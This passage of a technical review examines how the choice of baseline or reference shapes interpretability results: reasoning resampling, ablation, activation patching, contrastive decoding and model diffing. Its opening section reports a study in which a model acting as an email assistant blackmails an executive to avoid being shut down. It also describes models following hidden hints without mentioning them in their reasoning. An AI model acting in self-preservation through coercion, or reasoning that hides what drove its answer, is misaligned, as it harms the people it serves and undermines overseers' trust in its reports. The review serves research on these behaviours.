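Researchers have also tested a model's reasoning by inserting sentences into it. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) compared this with resampling in a scenario where a model working as an email assistant learns that it will be shut down and that the executive responsible is having an affair. The inserted sentences expressed doubt, ethical concerns or other reasons to reconsider blackmail. Sentences written by hand, taken from another model or taken from the same model in a different context had effects clustered near zero. Resampled sentences, which the model itself produced at that point and which had the intended meaning, had larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail. The model also continued as if the sentence were absent after 11% of the resampled sentences, compared with 25% to 28% of the others.

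An auditor who used only handwritten sentences could therefore conclude that the written reasoning hardly affects the decision, even though the more natural insertions show that it can. However, the sentences may not have been otherwise equivalent, since two sentences expressing "doubt" can differ in how specific or forceful they are.

Removing an idea is harder than adding one, because the model may generate it again later. Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling until the idea did not reappear, and compared those runs with runs that contained the original sentence. With a single resampling, all kinds of sentence had seemed about equally important to the decision to blackmail. With the stricter reference, sentences that formed a plan stood out, while statements about self-preservation, such as saying that the model's survival comes first, had almost no effect (a divergence of about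 0.001 to 0.003).

The result for plans is less convincing than the one for self-preservation. A run in which the model never returns to a plan for blackmail is unlikely to end in blackmail, whatever made the plan disappear. Selecting runs by what the model wrote later can therefore create a difference that removing one sentence would not have caused. For self-preservation statements, this selection would more likely exaggerate the effect than hide it, so a measured effect near zero is stronger evidence. That evidence concerns only the written statements, and Macar and colleagues do not rule out that something like self-preservation influences the model internally.

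Text in a prompt can also keep affecting a model's answer after it is removed, if the reasoning it influenced is kept. In another experiment, the researchers gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint favoring a wrong answer, and selected 40 cases in which the hint worked but the model's reasoning never mentioned it. They then removed the hint, kept the first part of the reasoning and let the model continue. The more of the old reasoning they kept, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, with no single decisive sentence. Deleting a sentence from a prompt but keeping the reasoning that followed it therefore gives an over-constrained reference, because that reasoning already carries part of the sentence's influence.

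Du and colleagues found a related shift when they added a suggested verdict to questions about who was in the wrong in a personal dispute. The share of responses with at least one consequential step fell from 58% to 15%, and the model agreed with the suggested verdict 95% of the time. The prompt had largely determined the answer before the reasoning began, so every reasoning step can score low even when the answer depends strongly on the prompt.

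*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit* (2026) raises a more general objection: when a step is changed and the model continues, it may compensate in what it writes next. The paper proposes changing the model's parameters to target one step while leaving the later text unchanged. Compensation is a problem if the question is whether the model used the step. But if the model would have reached the same answer by another route, the answer did not depend on that step in the sense used so far. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) treats such recovery as a sign that a step is dispensable. It replaces a step with a faulty one and lets the model continue, and it found many dispensable steps, though in only ten questions. Its reference is also harsher than ordinary resampling, because a faulty step can mislead the model as well as deprive it of the original.

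### When different baselines answer different questions

Changing the baseline can reverse a ranking, which may make attribution scores seem arbitrary. Higgs and colleagues and Chen, Lundberg and Lee both give the usual reply, that each baseline answers a different question. This reply works well for the elderly patient and the temperature maps, because we can state each question in a sentence and name someone who would want the answer. The scores in these cases differ without contradicting each other, just as the distances to Paris from London and from Rome do.

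Disagreement between baselines is a problem when they are supposed to answer the same question. A researcher who replaces part of a photograph with black, gray or a blur usually wants to know what the model would do if that part showed nothing. If the three replacements give different scores, they cannot all be good estimates of the answer. Picard and colleagues found that, for most standard baselines, networks confidently assign a class even to an image made entirely of the baseline, so an image that looks empty to a person may not be neutral for the network.

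It also fails when the conclusion omits the baseline. "Integrated gradients is more faithful than saliency" is a claim about two methods in general, so a deletion test that reverses the ranking under another baseline is evidence against it. Narrowing the claim to "more faithful when zero replaces the pixels" avoids this problem but makes the claim much less useful to someone choosing a method. When a report of the scores omits the baseline, or the analyst set it unknowingly by standardizing the data, readers cannot tell what the scores measure.

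Resampling avoids part of this difficulty for a model's own reasoning, because what the model would otherwise have written is well defined once the researcher fixes the sampling settings. For a sentence in a user's prompt, the model can generate a plausible replacement, but what the user would otherwise have written depends on the user, so the researcher still has to choose a baseline.

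## Removing a model component by zero, average or resampled values

Researchers can also intervene inside a model. Most language models are transformers, whose components share information through a channel called the residual stream. Each component reads from the stream and adds its result to it. The main components are attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and MLP blocks, which are small networks that process each position separately. To ablate a component, researchers overwrite its activations, which are the numbers it produces, and measure how much the model's output changes.

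In activation patching, the new value comes from another run of the model. *PatchLens* (2026) explains the procedure with two landmarks:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completes with "Paris", and save its activations.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome".
3. Run the Colosseum prompt again, but overwrite the activation at one layer and position with the saved Eiffel Tower value.
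4. Check whether the output has moved from "Rome" toward "Paris".

If it has, that activation carried information that distinguishes the two landmarks. Researchers repeat this for many layers, positions and pairs of prompts.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, describe four common replacements:

- Zero ablation sets the activation to zero.
- Mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset.
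- Resample ablation uses its value on another input, chosen at random.
- Counterfactual ablation uses its value on a matched prompt that lacks the information under study, such as the same sentence with different names.

Zero, mean and resample ablation remove all the information a component carries about the current input. Counterfactual ablation keeps some of it, because the replacement values come from a matched prompt that shares most of its words with the original. This controls for nuisance differences such as sentence structure, but it can also hide an effect. For example, a component that indicates that the next word is a name does so on both prompts, so swapping its values changes nothing. The matched prompt is therefore too similar to the original for studying how the model predicts that a name comes next.

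### A component that always writes 5

Suppose a component adds 5 to the output on every input. Zero ablation lowers the output by 5 each time, so the component looks vital. Mean ablation replaces the 5 with its average, which is also 5, so the output doesn't change and the component looks irrelevant. Both results are correct, because the output depends on the 5 but the component carries no information about the input.

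Someone who wants to delete the component to save memory needs the first result, and someone looking for the components that distinguish Paris from Rome needs the second. An engineer can also use both results by replacing the component with a fixed 5. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) shrink models this way in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*.

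Two more invented components, each with two equally common values, show what else can differ. The table gives the average squared change in the output, and its last column uses the constant that changes the output least.

| What the component writes | What the model outputs | Zero | Mean | Resample | Best constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 5 | That value | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 or 6 | That value | 26 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
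| −5 or 5 | Its square, always 25 | 625 | 625 | 0 | 0 |

The component that writes 4 or 6 carries information, and every method detects it. But under zero ablation, 25 of the 26 comes from removing the average value of 5, and only 1 comes from losing the variation between 4 and 6. Resampling gives 2 because both the original and the replacement vary.

If a component writes −5 or 5 equally often and the next layer squares the value, which of the two it writes does not affect the output. Mean ablation replaces the value with its average, 0, which the next layer never receives in normal use. This causes a large change in the output, even though no information that affects the output was lost.

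### The constant that does the least harm

Li and Janson call the loss of information "deletion" and the damage from the replacement value "spoofing". A spoofed value can make later layers treat the input as a different one, or put them in a state that never occurred in training. To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson propose optimal ablation, which replaces the component's activation with the constant

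a* = the value of a that minimizes E[L(output with the component set to a, original output)]

Here L is a measure of the difference between two outputs, and E is the average over the task's inputs.

No replacement that is independent of the input can have a lower average loss than a*, which is defined as the constant with the lowest average loss. Zero and mean ablation also use constants, so they cannot do better. Resample ablation picks a value at random, so its expected loss is an average of the losses for different constants, which cannot be lower than the lowest of them. The proof doesn't cover counterfactual ablation, whose replacement value depends on the input. There is no formula for a*, so Li and Janson start from the mean and adjust it by gradient descent, which may not find the exact minimum.

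They compared the methods on GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The task was indirect object identification, in which the model reads text such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary".

| Method | Optimal ablation's loss as a share of this method's loss (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
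| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

Li and Janson attribute all loss in excess of optimal ablation's to spoofing, because the optimal constant also carries no information about the input. By that standard, spoofing accounts for about two thirds of the median component's loss under mean ablation and almost nine tenths under zero ablation. This follows from their definitions, which also count the constant 5 as spoofing, although an engineer who deleted that component would call the loss real.

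The choice of replacement also affected where a fact seemed to be stored. In causal tracing, researchers corrupt the subject of a sentence, such as "Eiffel Tower", then restore some of the model's normal activations and measure how much of the correct answer's lost probability returns. Li and Janson found that in the larger GPT-2 XL, the best group of five neighboring attention layers restored 20.2% of the lost probability when they corrupted the subject with random noise and 42.6% when they used an optimized constant. The apparent contribution of a stretch of middle layers fell from an average of 7.0% with noise to 1.7% with the constant.

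### Circuits that change with the replacement

A circuit is a small set of components and connections that is enough for the model to perform a task. To test a circuit's faithfulness, researchers ablate everything outside it and check whether the output stays about the same. This replaces most of the model, so the choice of replacement values matters even more than when ablating a single component.

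Li and Janson cite a 2024 review by Fred Zhang and Neel Nanda that recommends counterfactual prompts. Also in 2024, Joseph Miller, Bilal Chughtai and William Saunders reported that faithfulness scores are sensitive to the ablation method, according to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026).

García-Carrasco and colleagues had GPT-2 small predict the last letter of three-letter acronyms. Their program ablated each component in turn, starting from the last layer, and deleted it if the output barely changed. With mean ablation, the model could shrink by 33%, keeping only 2 of its 144 attention heads, and still have 100% accuracy. With zero ablation, accuracy collapsed once the reduction passed about 20%. The choice of ablation value therefore greatly changed how much of the model the task appeared to need.

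*Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports an even larger change. The paper replaces the connections excluded from a circuit with values from a corrupted prompt. With mean ablation instead, circuits for a code-documentation task scored 0.00 in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, but the one in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92.

Small circuits score much better under optimal ablation. For circuits with 1,000 connections on the task with Mary and John, Li and Janson found losses 32% lower than with counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than with mean ablation and 88% lower than with resampling. They argue that spoofing makes circuits look worse under the other methods. Spoofing probably explains part of the difference, but optimal ablation also tunes a constant for every ablated component to suit the task. The constants can't carry information about the current input, but they can push the output toward the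 kind of answer the task requires, so some of the improvement may come from the tuning and not from the circuit.

Makou and colleagues used several replacements to check a claim about specialization. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, open language models of different sizes, on a task of copying a token from earlier in the text. Circuits extracted with rare tokens had somewhat different connections from those extracted with common ones. To see whether these differences mattered, the researchers added the connections found for only one frequency band to a core that all bands shared, then measured the gain in accuracy on that band and on the others.

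| Model | Resample (own band / other bands) | Zero | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m | 0.304 / 0.282 | 0.127 / 0.127 | 0.401 / 0.386 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.450 / 0.434 | 0.001 / 0.002 | 0.361 / 0.293 |
| Pythia-1b | 0.513 / 0.485 | 0.001 / 0.001 | 0.427 / 0.358 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 0.756 / 0.733 | 0.004 / 0.003 | 0.141 / 0.093 |

With resampling, the connections helped their own band slightly more than other bands, and the difference was statistically significant in every model. The difference disappeared with zero ablation and was not significant with mean ablation, so Makou and colleagues conclude that it was probably an artifact of resampling. The table supports this only weakly. In the three largest models, zero ablation reduces accuracy so much that the added connections help no band, so no difference could appear. Under mean ablation, the advantage in those models is larger than under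 resampling (0.05 to 0.07, compared with 0.02 to 0.03), though less certain. Their main finding holds either way, because most of the gain carries over to other bands under both resampling and mean ablation.

Accuracy also depends on how much of the model is replaced. The shared core's accuracy was between 0.12 and 0.62 when Makou and colleagues replaced every connection outside it. It rose to between 0.51 and 0.99 when they also kept all the outgoing connections of any component with at least one connection in the core.

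When two replacements yield different circuits, the cause may be the search itself, which is unstable. In the largest Pythia model, three circuits extracted from the same frequency band had only 21% to 27% of their connections in common, yet they performed almost equally well on each other's test data. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) found that changing the order in which the search visits the heads within a layer can produce a substantially different circuit. Comparing two replacements therefore requires repeated runs with each one.

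Some conclusions hold when the replacement value changes. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) extracted circuits for six tasks in five models. When the circuits consisted of heads and MLP blocks, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit did. For circuits of individual neurons, the gap was 29.4 points. These experiments used zero ablation, and the conclusions held when they were repeated with mean ablation. One likely reason is that the study compared ablations with other ablations, including the removal of an equal number of random components of the same type, which cancels out much of the damage that any ablation causes.

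### Activations outside the normal range

Using only real activations does not prevent spoofing, because a mixture of two normal states may not be normal. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove this with a circle in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a layer's normal states are the pairs of numbers within 1 of the origin. Both (1, 0) and (0, 1) are normal, but taking the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the origin. The same can happen with any shape of normal region except a box aligned with the axes. Grant and colleagues also found that three popular kinds of intervention produce abnormal states in practice.

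An internal state outside the model's normal range is harmless if later layers ignore the unusual part, but misleading if it activates a pathway that the model never uses on real inputs, because the intervention can then produce the expected answer through that pathway. Grant and colleagues reduce the problem by training interventions with a penalty for leaving the normal range, but the penalty does not distinguish misleading states from harmless ones.

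In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models to test whether researchers can recognize those cases. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt but could respond to abnormal activations. Liu and Chen switched the pathways off to see which successful interventions had depended on them.

Two standard measures of how far the replaced activation lies from normal ones did poorly. On a task about "he" and "she", their AUC was between 0.21 and 0.46, so interventions that worked through a planted pathway tended to look more normal than the others. Liu and Chen's own test forces later neurons back into the range seen in normal runs with the same answer, and measures how much of the decision disappears. Its AUC was 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of range. When each neuron stayed in range and only the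 combination was abnormal, the AUC fell to 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models. A refined version did better in some of these cases, but no method was reliable in all of them.

In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range. The share was about 30% in one experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, where the search for an intervention had to avoid the directions that most plausibly carried the real signal. Searching also made the planted pathways a bigger problem. When easily visible pathways were present during optimization on the "he" and "she" task, 81% to 100% of successful interventions worked mainly through them. Optimal ablation also searches for a value that gives the desired output, so it could have the same weakness, although Liu and Chen did not test it.

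Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put the different replacements on one scale. They studied models that judge whether a statement is true, using pairs of statements that differ in one fact. A dose of 1 is the component's normal value, −1 is its value for the opposite statement, and 0 is the midpoint:

dose = 2(midpoint − replacement) / (opposite value − normal value)

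Suppose a component writes 6 for true statements and 4 for false ones. For a true statement, mean ablation gives a dose of 0, and resampling gives 1 or −1, depending on whether the sampled statement is true or false. Zero ablation gives 2(5 − 0)/(4 − 6) = −5 for a true statement and +5 for a false one. In both cases, instead of removing the signal, zero ablation sends later layers a "false" signal five times as strong as a real false statement would produce.

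### Backup components

Ablation can also make a component look less important than it is. In the sentence about Mary and John, three attention heads called name movers help GPT-2 small answer "Mary". *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured the margin between the model's scores for the correct and incorrect names. Removing all three heads lowered the margin only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads roughly tripled their direct contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68.

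*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* classes such cases as overdetermination, as when several assassins kill the same victim. The answer hardly depends on the three heads in the sense that it would be almost the same without them, but that does not mean that they do nothing in the intact model, or that the model can do without heads that move names. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as removing each group separately did in total.

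One way to measure the hidden contribution is to estimate a head's direct effect on the output and compare it with the effect of removing the head. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) uses a formula from Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda for this:

change in the answer's score ≈ −direct effect + self-repair

If a head directly adds 2.0 to the score but removing it lowers the score by only 0.5, the rest of the model has made up the other 1.5 through self-repair. In that paper, the self-repair for one name mover grew with further training on the task. The same ablation can therefore seem less damaging after training even if the head directly adds as much to the score as before.

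A second remedy is to hold the backups at their normal outputs so that they can't respond to the removal. When Gong and colleagues did this while removing the name movers, the margin fell by a further 0.57. The remedy requires knowing which heads are the backups, and measurements on the intact model may not reveal them. For example, if the output is the larger of A and B, and B is always slightly smaller than A, removing B changes nothing until A is gone.

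Gong and colleagues' method, conditional co-ablation, measures the effect of removing each head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the name movers. It then ranks heads by how much their effect grows between the two measurements. The ranking identified the eight known backup heads with an AUC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. When the researchers removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the AUC fell to about 0.40, so the method was not just detecting heads that respond to any disruption. The user still has to know the main components in advance. In tests on other groups of heads, the ranking agreed only weakly with measured repair, with an average rank correlation of 0.12.

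Backups are one example of a more general limit on patching one component at a time. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove that the measured effect includes interactions with other components, and that these interactions grow with the distance between the original and replacement activations. A replacement close to the normal value therefore reduces the problem, but it does not show how two heads interact. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) argues that showing this requires changing both heads together.

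Ahmad and colleagues dispute the idea that backups switch on after the main component is lost. They held the main component at several strengths and measured how much other parts of the model contributed to the answer. For 68 of 81 parts, the contribution changed roughly linearly with that strength, and for 52 of these it rose as the main signal weakened. If a backup switched on only after a failure, its contribution would have stayed flat and then jumped. They had selected parts associated with words for truth and falsity, so these proportions may not apply to the rest of the model.

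They found the same pattern in seven of the ten heads they could test in GPT-2 small's name circuit. This fits Gong and colleagues' finding that the backups already contributed 0.57 before anything was removed. If the relationship is linear, a single ablation measures one point on the line, so two researchers who use different replacements can report different amounts of self-repair for the same model. Measuring at several chosen doses gives the slope, which does not depend on the replacement as long as the doses stay between −1 and 1. Below −1 the response levels off, so the line would not predict the effect of zero ablation in the example above, where the dose is −5.

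## Comparing two models in contrastive decoding and fine-tuning studies

An ablation compares a normal run of a model with an altered one. Researchers can also compare the predictions of two separate models, or of one model given two versions of an input. Contrastive decoding uses the difference between the predictions to choose the next token. Studies of fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller and more specific dataset, use it to find what that training changed. Researchers can also use the difference over a whole document to test whether the document was in a model's training data.

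### The rule and the choice of weak model

A language model that always writes its most likely next token tends to repeat itself, while one that draws tokens at random tends to drift off topic. Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, proposed correcting a strong model by subtracting a weak one, because small models have these faults even more often than large ones. At each step the rule is:

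choose the token with the largest log p(strong) − log p(weak), among tokens with p(strong) ≥ α × the highest p(strong)

Li and colleagues set α to 0.1, so a token needs at least a tenth of the probability of the strong model's top token. Suppose the strong model gives token A a probability of 0.50, token B 0.20 and every other token less than 0.05. Only A and B pass the filter, and the weak model decides between them:

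| Weak model | p(weak) of A | p(weak) of B | Score of A | Score of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 2.30 | B |
| Second | 0.10 | 0.15 | 1.61 | 0.29 | A |

The filter is essential because a nonsense token can have the highest ratio of strong-model to weak-model probability. In one example, "NetMessage" had a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹ under the strong model and 8 × 10⁻¹⁴ under the weak one, a larger ratio than that of any sensible token. Without the filter, the text's MAUVE score, which measures similarity to human writing on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.92 to 0.01. The filter also allows obvious tokens to be chosen when the models agree. After "unic", both models give "orn" a probability close to 1, so its ratio is also close to 1, but no other token passes the filter.

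Li and colleagues weakened the second model in three ways:

- They used the smallest model in the same family, such as one with 125 million parameters against one with 13 billion. In tests with GPT-2 models, the text improved as the gap in size grew.
- They adjusted its temperature, a setting that flattens or sharpens the probabilities. A very flat weak model no longer penalized repetition, but temperatures from 0.5 to 1.5 worked well.
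- They let it see only the last token of the prompt, so that the subtraction would reward text that fits the rest. This made little difference: judges found the result more coherent in 42% of comparisons and less coherent in 40%.

Using the same model on both sides over-constrained the reference and produced very repetitive text, because two identical models offer no contrast. A reference can also be too weak. With a trigram model, which predicts each word from only the previous two, the MAUVE score was 0.73, compared with 0.91 to 0.94 in the main experiments. A trigram model is an under-constrained reference for this purpose because it makes many mistakes that the strong model would never make, so subtracting it does not target the strong model's own faults.

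The right weak model also depends on the task. For summarization, Li and colleagues got worse results when they subtracted a small summarization model than when they subtracted nothing. The small model's most likely summaries were already good, so the subtraction penalized good text.

O'Brien and Lewis (2023) found a similar pattern in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*. On grade-school mathematics problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter weak model raised the accuracy of a 65-billion-parameter model from 51.0% to 56.8%, while a 7-billion-parameter weak model lowered it. On trivia questions, accuracy fell from 72.2% to 69.9% even with the smaller weak model. One likely reason is that the weak model already knows many common facts, so subtracting its scores penalizes correct answers.

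They also checked whether the filter alone could explain the improvement in mathematics. When the model solved each problem 20 times and gave its most common answer, the full method raised accuracy from 68.0% to 74.0%, but the filter without the subtraction did not improve accuracy significantly. The same check has given a different result in models that take images as input.

### The dispute over hallucinated objects

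Models that answer questions about images sometimes describe objects that are not there. A common explanation is that they rely too much on which words usually go together, so that a table in the picture makes them mention a chair. Several methods try to correct this by subtracting the same model's predictions for a degraded input, which should reflect these language habits more than the image. Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) adds noise to the image, instruction contrastive decoding (ICD) adds a misleading instruction, and self-introspective decoding (SID) keeps only the least relevant parts of the image. Other versions remove the image completely. Most of them compute

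new score = score with the real input + strength × (score with the real input − score with the degraded input)

and then apply a filter like the one above.

Researchers often test these methods on POPE, a benchmark of questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?", where half the correct answers are yes. In *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, Yin, Si and Wang (2025) argue that the reported improvements have nothing to do with hallucination. On one set of questions, the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA model answered yes only 39.2% of the time, so answering yes more often was likely to help. VCD raised that share to 46.4% and accuracy from 87.1% to 88.6%. On another set, where the model already answered yes 54.0% of the time, VCD raised the share to 63.3% and lowered accuracy from 80.9% to 78.0%.

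The push comes from the reference. Given a noisy image, the model mostly answered no instead of hallucinating objects, and subtracting those predictions favors yes. To show that such a push is enough, Yin and colleagues tried two tricks that involve no degraded input. One added "Answer Yes if possible" to the question, and the other changed the answer to yes whenever the two probabilities were close. These are the results on the first set:

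| Method | Accuracy | Share of yes answers |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely answer, no contrast | 87.1% | 39.2% |
| VCD | 88.6% | 46.4% |
| SID | 87.9% | 42.4% |
| Added instruction | 87.6% | 40.2% |
| Yes when close | 89.6% | 44.2% |

The filter matters when the model samples its answers at random, as in many published tests. Suppose the correct answer is "no", and the model gives "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%. Without the filter, it will be wrong 8.8% of the time. If the filter requires at least one tenth of the top answer's probability, "yes" would need 9.12%, so the filter removes it and the model always answers correctly. The result here is the same as with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token.

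Yin and colleagues conclude that the filter accounts for nearly all the improvement when answers are sampled randomly. Their figures support this for ICD and SID but less clearly for VCD. Averaged over three models and three sets of questions, accuracy rose by 1.4 percentage points with the filter alone, 0.9 with ICD, 1.2 with SID and 2.0 with VCD, so the filter explains about 70% of VCD's gain. For the LLaVA model above, almost all the rest of VCD's gain came from the one set where the model had answered yes too rarely, but the other two models show no such clear pattern.

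Matching a method's score with a trick does not prove that the method works the same way. Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, therefore examined the contrast itself. They took the questions that LLaVA answered with "yes", about 260 of them wrongly and 3,453 correctly, and checked whether the contrast pushed the wrong answers toward "no" more strongly than the correct ones. The AUC was 0.691 for SID, 0.639 for ICD and 0.523 for VCD, which is not distinguishable from chance. VCD pushed 96.5% of the wrong answers further toward "yes".

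The study also explains this result by showing that a simple classifier, given the model's internal activity on the degraded input, could still tell fairly well whether the object was in the image. Most of this information cancels in the subtraction because it is present on both sides. The degraded input is an over-constrained reference because it still contains much of the information that the degradation was supposed to remove.

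Bendre and colleagues dismiss ICD and SID too, partly because the difference between wrong and correct answers explains less than 3% of the variation in the contrast. This is weaker evidence against the methods than it seems, because only 7% of the yes answers were wrong. With groups this unequal, an AUC of 0.69 corresponds to about 3% of the variation if the scores are normally distributed. Bendre and colleagues also object that SID pushes even hallucinated answers toward yes, by 1.61 in log-odds. But it pushes correct answers further, by 3.11, so subtracting a constant would remove the shared push and keep the difference.

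In another test, they replaced the contrast with one constant for all questions. The best constant raised accuracy from 85.49% to 86.86%, more than any of the three methods did. This shows that applying the same shift to every question is enough to produce the reported gains. The comparison is not quite fair, because they tuned the constant on these questions but did not tune the contrastive methods in the same way.

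The evidence from image captions is stronger, because a push toward yes cannot help there. The share of LLaVA's captions that mentioned an absent object was:

| Method | Captions with an absent object |
|---|---|
| Random sampling | 57.4% |
| VCD with filter | 57.2% |
| SID with filter | 51.8% |
| Filter alone | 53.4% |
| Random noise in place of VCD's contrast, with filter | 51.4% |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0% |

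Greedy decoding also did best on the other two models. VCD's contrast did worse than noise with the same average and spread, so it seems to have canceled most of the filter's benefit. SID did slightly better than the filter alone on this model but worse on the other two.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONCOR*, present the best evidence in favor of the contrast. They showed models 2,000 photographs and asked which of five objects was in each. In the main test, only one was. They measured how much the contrast raised the score of the real object compared with the average for the absent ones, before any filter. A push that affects all five options equally does not change this measure. The results for LLaVA were:

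| Method | Images where the contrast favors the real object | Accuracy at strength 1 | Accuracy at strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contrast | | 71.1% | 71.1% |
| VCD | 41.6% | 69.2% | 63.3% |
| ICD | 93.6% | 77.5% | 83.2% |
| SID | 74.7% | 81.5% | 77.2% |
| AvisC | 98.3% | 83.1% | 87.2% |

AvisC, like SID, alters the model's internal representation of the image. In the answers it corrected, it raised the score of the real object by 17.44 and the score of the highest-scoring absent object by 16.16. A method can therefore reduce hallucination even while raising the scores of hallucinated objects. SID corrected 288 wrong answers and made 81 correct ones wrong. Strengthening the contrast increased both its useful and harmful changes, and accuracy fell.

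SID and AvisC improved accuracy in all four models that Chen and colleagues tested, while ICD reduced it in two. Part of the improvement may simply come from making the model more confident. If a reference gave all five options the same score, subtracting it at strength 1 would double the differences between the options without adding any information about the image. The contrast would also "favor" the real object whenever the model already did. Chen and colleagues describe their measure as sampling accuracy, and if they sampled the model's answers, extra confidence alone would raise it. A comparison with greedy decoding would show whether this happened.

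All three studies are evidence against using a noisy image as the reference. They do not justify the broader conclusion that contrastive decoding cannot reduce hallucination, because neither Yin and colleagues nor Bendre and colleagues tested AvisC.

### Amplifying what fine-tuning changed

Developers usually check a new model with a fixed set of tests. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) points out that such tests cover only risks that people have already thought of. Comparing the new model with an earlier one could reveal changes that nobody thought to test for.

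Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* does this by exaggerating the difference between a fine-tuned model and its base, the model from which fine-tuning started:

log p(amplified) = log p(tuned) + α × [log p(tuned) − log p(base)] + a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1

Here α is the strength of the amplification. Suppose a harmful reply has a probability of 0.1% in the base model and 0.4% in the fine-tuned one. An auditor would need hundreds of attempts to see it. With α = 2, the probability rises to about 6%, so a few dozen attempts are usually enough.

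*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) applies the formula in reverse, extrapolating from the fine-tuned model past the base to bring back failures that fine-tuning suppressed. It notes that the same α produces a different shift for each fine-tuned model, because the underlying differences vary in size. Two audits of different models at α = 2 are therefore not equivalent tests. The paper instead compares amplified models by their Kullback–Leibler divergence from the base. Too much amplification makes the text incoherent, which limits how rare a behavior the method can reveal.

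### Features that only seem new

A crosscoder compares the internal activations of a base model and its fine-tuned version by learning one dictionary of features for both. Ideally, each feature corresponds to a single concept. On a given text, a feature has the same strength in both models, but each model has its own vector for it. Adding up a model's vectors, weighted by these strengths, should approximately reproduce that model's activations. If a feature's vector has zero length in the base model, this suggests, but does not prove, that fine-tuning created the concept.

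Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, show that this conclusion is often wrong. To keep the number of active features small, the original training method adds a penalty:

penalty for a feature = strength × (length of its base vector + length of its chat vector)

The crosscoder's penalty can make a shared concept look exclusive to one model in two ways. If the concept contributes only a little to the base model's activations, setting its base vector to zero may reduce the penalty by more than it increases the reconstruction error. The penalty is also the same whether the models share a feature or each have a separate copy. With a strength of 3 and two vectors of length 2, the penalty is 3 × (2 + 2) = 12 for a shared feature and 3 × 2 + 3 × 2 = 12 for two separate copies. The crosscoder may therefore represent one shared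 concept as two features, each exclusive to one model.

To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues took each supposedly chat-only feature and divided how well it explained the base model's activations by how well it explained the chat model's. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. In Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model with a base and a chat version, most of the 3,176 features that the crosscoder labeled chat-only failed this test. Another training method, which keeps only the strongest features and does not penalize vector length, largely fixed the problem.

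They confirmed this by adding features to the base model's activations and passing the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. With the improved crosscoder, the half of the features that looked most chat-specific closed 50% of the gap between the models' predictions over the first nine tokens, and the other half closed 6%. With the original crosscoder, the features that looked most chat-specific did no better than the rest.

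The base model was a suitable reference in both cases, but the original crosscoder described it inaccurately. A warning sign was that researchers writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability publication, had consistently found nearly the same number of exclusive features in both models, and that these features were often similar. One would expect both results if the crosscoder were splitting shared concepts in two.

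Even the improved method misses much of the difference between the models. Over full responses, the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reproduce accounted for at least as much of that difference as its features did. Minder and colleagues also could not distinguish a new concept from an old one that the chat model uses in new situations. OpenAI found that selecting features by differences in attribution, rather than in activation, identified more features that could steer a model toward or away from misbehavior.

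### Traces of narrow training

A simpler method averages the differences between the two models' activations. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) ran 33 fine-tuned models and their originals on 10,000 random web texts and averaged the difference at each of the first five tokens. They converted these averages into words, or added them to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered unrelated requests. With the averages added, a model trained on risky financial advice wrote about high-growth stocks when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

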